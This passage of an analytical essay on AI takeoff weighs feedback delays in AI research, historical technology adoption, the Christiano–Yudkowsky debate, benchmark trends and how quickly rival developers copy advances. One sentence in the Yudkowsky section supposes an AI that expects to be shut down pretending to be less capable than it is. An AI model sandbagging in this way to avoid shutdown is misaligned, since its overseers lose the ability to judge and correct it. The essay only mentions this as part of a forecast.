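Nobody has measured the delay well. Burtsev assumed half a year in his main simulations. When he compared ways of organising research, he assumed 0.3 years for closed laboratories, 0.5 for an open group of developers and a full year for competing national blocs. Despite their shorter delay, the closed laboratories took about 6.1 years to get from what he labels general intelligence to superintelligence, while the open group took 2.8. Advances that passed between the open developers strengthened the feedback for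 all of them, which more than made up for the longer delay.

### What fills the delay

Researchers at an AI developer first have to test an idea in experiments. If it works, they may have to train a new model with it, check the model and fit it into their own tools before it can help with other work. How long this takes depends on the advance. Engineers who find a faster way to run an existing model can use it the same week, but an improvement to training has to wait for the next training run.

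AI can speed up some of these steps much more than others. A six-month cycle might consist of one month of programming, two of experiments, two of training and one of testing and release. Making the programming ten times as fast would cut the cycle to 5.1 months. To cut it to one month, the developer would also have to shorten the experiments and the training, perhaps by learning more from smaller ones.

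Construction can also delay the next advance. Data centres need power, cooling and networking, which take longer to build than software. In one of Burtsev's simulations, developers have twice the computing capacity they need when they reach general intelligence but run short before they reach superintelligence. He assumed that reaching superintelligence takes a hundred times as much computing power as reaching general intelligence, so the simulation shows how a shortage could arise but does not predict one.

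A much longer feedback loop runs through the rest of the economy. Customers buy AI, their payments fund more research, and other industries invent things that make the AI more useful. Customers usually have to change how they work before any of this happens on a large scale. Two forecasters can therefore agree that feedback in AI is strong but disagree about its speed, because one has in mind the loop inside a developer and the other the loop through its customers.

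### Why electric factories took forty years

Electrification shows how long the loop through customers can take. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. David (1990) found that in 1899, when electric motors had barely begun to replace steam in American factories, only 3% of homes had electric light. Electric motors did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1919. Devine (1983) counts 45 years from their first use in a factory to 1929, when they had largely replaced steam.

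The gain in productivity came even later than the motors. For about three decades, output in American manufacturing had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that it grew more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

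David and Wright blame much of the delay on serviceable factories built for steam or water power, which owners had little reason to tear down. Many owners just added an electric motor to turn an existing shaft that drove a group of machines. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small generators inside factories. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies built new plants and gave each machine its own motor. They could then change one department without stopping the others.

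But the labour market changed too. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work, whatever powered their machines. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other, so the surge does not show how much electricity would have done alone.

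The comparison with AI depends on what the new technology replaces. An AI developer can switch its researchers to a better model without rebuilding anything. A hospital or bank adopting the same model may have to replace old software, retrain staff and rewrite procedures, so its position is closer to that of the factory owner in 1900.

National statistics can make such a delay look longer than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a company adopting a new technology spends a lot of its workers' time on training and redesign. Statisticians mostly count the cost of this work but not the asset it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first and grows too fast later, when the investment pays off. After correcting for the investments that accompanied computer hardware and software, the three economists estimate that American productivity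 in 2017 was about 16% above the official level. Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence that companies gain nothing from it.

Electrification was not unusually slow. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. The average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the wait in the leading economies. The delay was also shorter for newer technologies, and applying the 45-year average to AI would ignore that trend.

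### Hanson's growth modes

Over a much longer period, the economy as a whole has learned to grow faster. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Doublings in that mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | 8.9 |
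| Farming | about 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

The actual doubling time around 2000 was about 15 years. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the world was still slowly moving from farming to industry, and that growth would approach the faster rate once the transition was complete.

If the next mode of growth sped up growth as much as earlier ones had, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Robin Hanson's 2008 estimate of a week to a month, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, started instead from the observed doubling time of 15 years. He also noted that each change of mode took much less time than one doubling in the old mode. The change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few hundred.

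Hanson expected another change because machines could shorten the time it takes to produce a worker. Human labour earns most of the income in a modern economy, and a person takes many years to raise and educate. If machines could do most mental work, companies could build new workers as fast as they needed them, training one and then copying it. Hanson thought that producing workers more quickly might by itself double or quadruple the growth rate, and that falling computer prices would then raise it further. This argument does not require machines to become smarter than people.

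The evidence for the historical pattern is weaker than the precise figures make it look. Hanson had only 54 data points, and his figures for the time before 10,000 BC came from two rough estimates of the human population. His fit includes only two changes from one human growth mode to another. When he refitted his preferred model using data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. A simpler version he liked less predicted 35-fold growth. His preferred model did fit the data better than a single curve of ever-accelerating growth, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%. The single curve would also have reached infinity in 2004. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode within a century.

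Even so, the record is a good reason not to treat today's growth rate as a natural limit. We can't use it to predict how soon a faster mode will come, because farming and industry each came after a very long period in which the old rate seemed permanent.

### Christiano's test

The words "slow" and "fast" have caused much confusion in the debate about AI. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, would be moderate on this scale. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output currently doubles in about 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in modern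 history.

Hanson's forecast shows how close the two sides can be. He expected output to start doubling annually within three years of the first clear change if the next transition were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. If the growth rate rose by the same percentage every month during those three years, output would slightly more than double in the four years before annual doubling began, so this takeoff would barely count as slow.

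Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and somebody usually builds it earlier. If a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful, people will use it widely before the better one exists, and the economy will speed up in stages. He thinks the history of technology strongly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the largest exception.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in a chat they later published (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly ended the world. He said there would always be some earlier version of a technology, but it might have almost none of the later version's effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, its builders had a pile that was almost good enough. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at 20%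 of the speed of their successful aeroplane. He also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now had 10% of Amazon's value.

He also expected delays in the economy to keep weaker AI from having much effect. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he noted, but then had to wait for trials and approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed things up. Meanwhile, researchers would keep building prototypes far better than anything on sale. On this view, a slow economy makes the break sharper, because AI can improve a great deal before most people feel any effect. The break could be sharper still if an AI that expected to be shut down pretended to be less capable than it was.

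Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump in ability was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find any easy improvement long before it can produce such a jump. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the one relevant case without showing that AI would progress smoothly. He argued that human evolution shows a small change in design can bring much wider abilities.

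Both men expect AI eventually to speed up AI research, but they disagree about how useful an AI is just before it becomes very good at this. The evidence so far favours Christiano, because models that cannot yet run a research programme are already useful. By Anthropic's own measure, they lead about a quarter of its work on models. This does not rule out a later threshold, for example when AI no longer needs people to choose its experiments.

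The economic test may miss a gradual change in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve smoothly but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it dominates. A reader's reply shows how much depends on the growth rate, using an example in which AI can do everything people do and its output triples each year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI grows from almost nothing to half the economy. Together with ordinary growth, this is enough to double total output, so the takeoff counts as slow.

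If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would double in the year when AI went from an eighth of human output to 1.25 times human output. AI would have added only about 12% to the economy by the start of that year, and the takeoff would count as fast. AI's output would follow the same smooth kind of curve in both cases, so a sharp break in world output does not require a sudden discovery.

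Tom Davidson avoided this problem by forecasting how long it would take AI to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's mental tasks to all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% for less than three years, and 80% for less than ten. These odds assume that AI will be able to do all of these tasks by 2100. For the tasks in AI research alone, the chance of less than three years fell to 30%. He expected AI to automate its own research before most other work, so faster research would already be well under way by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks.

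### Slow customers and fast developers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. A model may pass a medical exam long before anyone knows how to use it safely in a hospital. Faster computers do little to shorten that delay, because developers often learn what goes wrong only by trying a product in practice, and they have to expand its use carefully where mistakes are dangerous.

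Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying a tool from reorganising work around it. They are answering the argument that AI doesn't have to wait for new factories because it spreads through phones and computers that people already own. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but which implied that it assisted with no more than about 3.5% of working hours. Usage has grown since then, but the distinction still matters because a count of users includes people who have only asked a chatbot for a recipe.

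The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers another reply in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, a developer uses AI to automate first its programming and then the rest of its research, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The developer is using its own technology, so it doesn't have to persuade hospitals or banks to change. It also knows the technology better than anyone else and can start using a new model before the public sees it. The adoption of electricity is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a developer can use AI to build better AI.

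This argument is a strong answer to a forecast based only on adoption lags. But a developer that doesn't wait for customers still has to run experiments, train models and check the results. Its research organisation may resemble the old factories more than the scenario assumes, especially if staff have to review work that AI produces faster than they can read it. The developer also depends on outsiders for chips and electricity, and on investors or customers to pay for them.

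Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about hospitals, and the AI Futures Project may be right about AI developers. The result would resemble the situation Yudkowsky described, in which AI improves rapidly inside a few companies while the wider economy changes little. Competition among developers depends first on the delay inside their own research, because a company can fall behind long before its customers finish adopting the previous model.

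### What recent measures show

The evidence for rapid progress in the models themselves is strong. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported a rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. It later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

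In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks do not give reliable results above that length. The tests therefore could not reliably distinguish a later model with twice that horizon from one with ten times. Growth in the horizon is also weak evidence about the feedback delay, because developers were adding chips and staff over the same period.

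Epoch AI's index has a wider range, and it has risen steadily since 2024. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, and reached 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, it estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress sped up once and then continued at about the same pace, even though developers kept adding research staff and computing power. If AI's help with research had already started a rapid acceleration, the index should have begun to rise faster.

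This steady rise fits Christiano's expectations, but Yudkowsky also expected trends to continue until shortly before the break. When the two looked for earlier signs, they agreed that quick success in the International Mathematical Olympiad would favor Yudkowsky's view and a large rise in economic growth would favor Christiano's. Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4% chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favors Yudkowsky's view, but it is only one result, and both had thought it unlikely. World output has not yet come close to doubling in four years.

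Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have had little value, and some may belong to products that will come out later. But the gap is also what we would expect if programmers finish their part sooner and then wait for the rest of the work to be done.

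A rough calculation shows how much the other steps could limit the gains from faster coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the other steps take as long as before, and each release needs as much code as before, then a rise of only 30% in releases implies that coding took about 36% of the work on each one. Even instant coding would then raise releases by at most about 56%. AI developers may do better than this, because they can redesign their research process around their own models and do not need to find new users for each improvement. But they would also have to speed up experiments, training and checking, and the rise in coding activity is not evidence that they have.

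## How quickly rivals copy an advance

Even with strong feedback and a short delay, a company will not get far ahead if its rivals soon have everything it discovers. Yudkowsky expected an AI project to keep most of its gains to itself, while Hanson expected them to spread. Economists call the part of an advance's benefit that reaches other firms a spillover. The faster the leader's research, the faster spillovers must be to keep rivals close. If rivals take a year to copy an advance, a leader that needs six months for each round of research completes two rounds in that time, and one that needs a month completes twelve.

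### How advances reach rivals

Rivals can learn about an advance from researchers' papers and talks, or by hiring researchers, who bring what they know, including which ideas failed. Suppliers who work for several competitors see what each is doing, and anyone can buy a product and take it apart. A rival may also find the same idea independently, which is more likely when everyone reads the same papers and buys the same chips.

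In AI, a follower can also send the leader's model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. This lets the follower copy a skill even if the method behind it is secret. The leader can make this harder by restricting access to its model or hiding the steps by which the model reached its answers.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 people in 130 lines of business which routes worked best for learning about a rival's new technology. The scale ran from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), and the answers averaged as follows:

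| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

A company's own research ranked first in both columns. It can lead to the same discovery and help the company work out what a competitor has done. Conversation ranked last on average but was among the most useful routes in some industries.

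Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel companies that ran minimills, plants that make steel from scrap. Ten of them traded technical know-how, sometimes with direct competitors, and some even trained a competitor's workers for free. An engineer with a problem would call someone he knew at another plant. The other engineer would help, expecting a favour in return, unless the answer was vital to his own plant's competitive position. Von Hippel had added the eleventh company, Quanex, which allowed no visitors, to his sample because other companies named it as an exception.

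Secrets also leaked by accident. Suppliers who came to sell or repair equipment noticed what the owners had modified and told the rest of the industry. One company kept a small improvement in its rolling process secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting.

This kind of trade depends on both sides having something to offer. A company far ahead of its competitors would get little in return and would consider more of its knowledge vital, so trade is least reliable for rivals that are far behind, which need it most.

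### How long copying took in other industries

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how soon rivals learn about new technology. On average, rivals learned within about 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop a technology. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

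A firm that knows how a rival's product works still needs time and money to bring a copy to market. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981, which covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the American Northeast. On average, copying a product cost about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long. The cost covered everything from research to building a factory and starting to sell, and the time ran from the start of the copier's research to the launch of its product. Copies already existed for 34 of the products, and the innovators estimated the cost and time of copying the other 14.

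The cost of copying varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either less than 40% or more than 90% of the cost of inventing the product. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent, often because the innovator had practical experience that no patent described. Patents offered limited protection. The typical patent raised the cost of copying by 11%, and competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

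A copy's lag behind the original depends heavily on when the copier starts. Suppose a company takes 36 months to develop a product, and its rivals hear about the project after 15 months, in the middle of Mansfield's range. If they start at once and need 70% as long, or about 25 months, their copies arrive four months after the original. If they wait until they can buy the product, their copies arrive 25 months after it. The figures for leak time and copying time come from different samples, so real cases may not combine them this way, but the example shows how much an early leak can shorten the lag.

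If AI cut the development time to six months, the product would be on sale before most such leaks occurred. Rivals would have to start from the product, but if copying took 70% of the innovator's time, they would still need only about four months. Faster development can therefore shorten copying time too. This assumes that rivals have AI tools as good as the leader's, which they might not if those tools are the advance they are trying to copy.

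Levin and colleagues asked about copying in many more industries, counting a copy only if it significantly affected the market. In 89 of 129 industries, the typical estimate of the time needed to copy a major unpatented product was one to three years. For an ordinary unpatented product, the typical estimate was a year or less in 85 industries. But respondents thought few companies could copy a major new product, most commonly estimating three to five. Copying by so few firms can stop one company from taking over an industry and still leave only a handful of companies in it.

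The survey is also relevant to Hanson's UberTool, which would have kept its best tools inside the company. Levin and colleagues found that secrecy protects production processes better than products, since a company has to show its products to customers. AI training methods count as processes. Yet processes took only slightly longer to copy than products. In 74 of the 129 industries, the typical estimate of the time needed to copy an ordinary unpatented process was a year or less.

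Being first can be profitable even when rivals copy quickly. Respondents rated a head start and experience in production as better protection than patents, and these ratings were almost unrelated to how long copying took in their industry. An innovator may have won customers and lowered its costs before the first copy appears. However, Mansfield reports, from limited data, that industries with low imitation costs tended to be less concentrated, which suggests that cheap copying goes with a larger number of competitors.

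Rivals take longer still to build on an advance. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how knowledge moves between American firms, and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has learned about a result, used it in new work and written that work up. In an industry where advances lead to more advances, this may be the more relevant lag, although AI researchers who publish online within weeks should be much faster.

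### How far open AI models trail closed ones

Most measurements of copying in AI compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, any company with suitable computers can build on it. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long a capability stays exclusive.

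In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, on its capabilities index. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Two closed models from November 2025 had similar scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 149.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which extends from below GPT-5.1 to about the level of the best closed model in April 2026. With this much uncertainty, a change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

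A small change in how one matches models with different scores can also change the lag considerably. The average lag for a gap of 8 points is only four months, but OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which differ by about 8 points, more than eight months apart.

These lags count the months since the leader was at the follower's present level. A lead, which is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level, equals the lag only if both move at the same steady pace. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year and the follower 12, and the follower is where the leader was four months ago. The leader is then 5 points ahead, and the follower needs five months to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a June 2026 comparison on a different index, found that the open model GLM-5.2, with 51 points, had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.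 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points, and the 3.4 months don't measure how long an open model would take to reach that score.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers, to keep their questions private, often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. Some testers choose these companies carefully, but the finding still doesn't justify simply doubling Epoch's four-month figure.

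The lag also varies with the task. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had put the lag at four to seven months. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

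A model that does well on tests may still not compete for customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, can do many of the paid coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but if the paper is broadly right, open models have become more serious competitors even though their measured lag has not shrunk.

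The closest rivals of a closed developer are usually other closed developers, and the lags between them can be much shorter. Within two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch's index. Meta reached 155 in April. Two weeks is too short to copy a finished model, so the first three companies must have made most of this progress in parallel, with similar ideas and chips and researchers who had often read the same papers. A company can therefore stop being the only one with a capability even if nobody copies its work.

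### The falling cost of catching up

A follower usually needs less computing power than the leader did to reach the same level. Epoch AI gives both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 a score of about 142. It estimates that DeepSeek trained its model with about an eighth of the computing power used for Claude. In a more extreme case, six months after xAI released Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored it with little more than 1% of the training computing power.

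The second comparison exaggerates the trend, because Grok 4 used a lot of computing power for its score. Within a month, GPT-5 had outscored it with about 13% of the computing power, although Epoch considers its figures for both models speculative. All of these figures also leave out a large part of the cost, including failed experiments, staff, and the computing power used to produce training data. If a follower trained on answers from a rival's model, the figures also omit what the rival spent on that model.

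Following is cheaper partly because the follower can skip the leader's mistakes. If the leader tried ten methods and one worked, a follower who learns which one it was needs to test only that one. Better hardware and algorithms also lower costs for everyone, but the leader can put its savings into a larger or better model. Matching last year's model may therefore become very cheap while matching today's remains very expensive.

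### Hidden models and scarce chips

Every public comparison dates an advance from when a developer releases a model or publishes its results. Suppose the leader uses a new model in its own research for five months before releasing it. Four months after that release, a follower releases a model of the same quality, which it has used internally for one month. The public lag is four months, but the leader had the capability eight months before the follower. The public lag would have matched the actual lag if both had held their models back for the same time.

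An unreleased model is also harder to copy. Rivals cannot train on its answers or study it as customers, so they have to rely on staff who change employers, leaks from suppliers, or finding the same ideas themselves. Outsiders can rarely tell how good such models are. For example, Epoch's table includes an AI assistant for mathematicians that Google DeepMind had not released, but has no overall score for it. A developer that uses AI mainly to improve its own AI has a good reason to delay releases, since it can benefit from its models without releasing them, and each release gives rivals something to copy.

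Developers have also become more secretive about models they do release. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 and the details of its training in March 2023. Epoch has estimated how much computing power went into GPT-4, but its table has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Mansfield's averages applied to AI, this secrecy would not last much longer than a year. That may still be long enough to help a company whose research cycle takes a month, since it could complete about twelve cycles in that time.

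The early record suggests that secrecy about methods is only one obstacle to copying an advance. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which Meta's Llama-3-405B eventually did. DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which was introduced in September 2024, though R1 did not fully catch up. GPT-4 plausibly took longer to match because copying it required much more computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about five times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as DeepSeek used for the May 2025 version of R1.

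Many companies can use the same idea at once, but they have to divide up the available chips. A rival that learns how the leader trained its model still needs enough chips to test the method as well as to train its own model. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, as in the less favourable of Whitfill and Wu's two cases, a follower with few chips cannot check whether a copied idea works. Better algorithms only partly make up for having fewer chips, because the leader can use them too.

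Still, chips alone do not keep a company ahead. If Epoch's estimates are roughly right, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing power to train as GPT-5 and scored lower. Companies that lack computing power can also rent it, if its owners are willing. The risk to competition is greatest if the company with the best methods also controls most of the chips.

### When rivals speed one another up

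Copying can speed up research across an industry as well as keep rivals level. In Burtsev's model, an improvement at one firm can make research at another more productive, and the second firm's improvements may then help the first. The model gives each firm a ratio of feedback to rising difficulty for its own advances, and a separate ratio for the advances of each other firm. A small gain grows across the industry if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these ratios is above one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the gain grows in each round once each firm's share of it has stopped changing.

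Take two identical firms, A and B. Each has a ratio of 0.8 from its own advances, so an improvement at either would fade if it worked alone. If each also receives 0.3 from the other, their combined ratio is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Suppose A makes an improvement worth one unit:

| Round | Gain at A | Gain at B | Total | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
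| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.13 |

The total grows by 10% in each round, so the industry accelerates, although neither firm would alone. A's advantage halves each round because it is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Self-sustaining acceleration can therefore bring competitors closer together.

Spillovers don't always shrink the leader's advantage. If each firm's own ratio were 1.4 and the spillover were still 0.3, A's advantage would grow by 10% a round, even though B benefited from everything A did. In this two-firm example, the advantage shrinks only if the spillover is larger than the amount by which a firm's own ratio exceeds one. A spillover large enough to keep rivals together when feedback is weak may therefore be too small when feedback is strong.

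Each firm also has to learn from the other. If A learned from B but kept all its own advances secret, the combined ratio would drop back to 0.8 and improvements at both firms would fade. A leader that hides its work may therefore slow its own progress, as Hanson suspected UberTool would. Secrecy hurts the leader less if its own ratio is already above one.

In Burtsev's closed-laboratory scenario, three laboratories share very little. The leader's own ratio starts at exactly one and the others start below it, and their capabilities diverge slowly as small differences add up over many cycles. The first laboratory reaches general intelligence after 10.4 years and superintelligence after 16.5. In an open group, where every developer's own ratio is below one but the developers share a lot, the first developer reaches general intelligence after about 9.8 years and superintelligence after about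 12.6, even though Burtsev gave the group 20% less research effort.

In his global-competition scenario, rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories. Each bloc's own ratio is below one, but spillover between the leading blocs raises the combined ratio to about 1.15. The blocs are the first of the three groups to reach general intelligence, after 9 years, but they take 13.4 years to reach superintelligence. The open group reaches it sooner, partly because the blocs have a longer feedback delay.

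Like Burtsev's other simulations, these are illustrations rather than forecasts. He had no measurements of how much one developer's advances raise the productivity of another's research. The lags between models are a poor substitute, because two developers can stay four months apart however much or little they learn from each other.

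## How a lead in time becomes a gap in capability

A company four months behind the leader may have a product that is almost as good or one that can hardly compete, depending on how much the leader improves in four months.

### Leads and doubling times

Suppose two developers improve along the same path, one of them some months after the other. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

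capability ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the lead. If capability doubles once a year, a four-month lead contains a third of a doubling, and the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower. With the same lead, the ratio is 2 if capability doubles every four months and 16 if it doubles every month.

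The last two figures assume that the follower still needs four months to catch up when progress is much faster. But the follower may have faster tools too. If copying speeds up in step with progress, the lead shrinks as fast as the doubling time, and the ratio doesn't change:

| Doubling time | Ratio if the lead stays at four months | Lead if copying speeds up in step | Ratio in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
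| 12 months | 1.26 | 4 months | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.3 months | 1.26 |
| 1 month | 16 | 10 days | 1.26 |

Much of the dispute about fast progress is over whether rivals stay the same amount of time behind the leader as progress speeds up. In his nanotechnology example, where a one-week lead becomes enormous, Yudkowsky assumes that rivals stay a week behind however fast the machines multiply. Someone who expects rivals to speed up as much as the leader has no reason to think that faster progress alone will widen the gap in capability.

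The truth may lie in between, because AI may not speed up every step of copying. Suppose the follower spends three of its four months on research, which AI makes twelve times as fast, and one month waiting for the leader's method to leak, which AI doesn't speed up. The lead then falls to 1.25 months. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is about 2.4, far below 16 but well above 1.26.

The meaning of a ratio also depends on what it measures. If capability means the efficiency of algorithms, and better algorithms work like extra computing power, the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that a twofold advantage corresponds to about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, and a sixteenfold advantage to about 18 points. Eighteen points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, a large gap that developers crossed in about a year.

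### When growth itself accelerates

If capability doubles at a steady rate, a fixed lead in time gives the leader a fixed ratio of capability over the follower. When the feedback strength is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last, so more doublings fit into the same lead and the ratio grows.

At a feedback strength of 1.2, the growth formula has a mathematical limit at which capability becomes infinite. Before that point, capability is proportional to

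1 ÷ (time left before the limit)⁵

The exponent is 5 because feedback strength exceeds one by 0.2, and the exponent is 1 divided by that excess. A follower four months behind on the same path has four more months left than the leader. When the leader has twelve months left, the follower has sixteen, and the ratio is (16 ÷ 12)⁵, or about 4. When the leader has four months left, the ratio is (8 ÷ 4)⁵, or 32.

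This looks like strong support for the idea that a small lead can become overwhelming. But the leader has to improve enormously before the ratio gets that large. If the first doubling takes 12 months, as in the earlier example, the figures are:

| Leader's time left | Leader's improvement since the start | Ratio to a follower four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 93 months | none yet | 1.2 |
| 12 months | about 28,000-fold | 4.2 |
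| 4 months | about 7 million-fold | 32 |

Progress would probably run into limits at some point, because chips and electricity are finite, experiments take time, and an algorithm can't become infinitely efficient. If progress stopped after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the gap would peak at about 2.2 and disappear when the follower reached the same limit four months later.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a similar result in a model with a ceiling on performance. Leaders at the ceiling gain nothing from further efficiency, while smaller companies use it to narrow the gap. The leaders may still keep their customers, for example by building AI into products that people already use. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adds that a leader may hit a bottleneck and slow down long before reaching any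 final limit, which also lets others catch up.

Catching up with a leader that has stopped can take longer than the original lag. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, a follower that had kept pace with the leader and got 80% of its progress from copying needs about twice its lag to catch up, while one that copied nothing needs exactly its lag. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, but both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements.

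### Bostrom's argument

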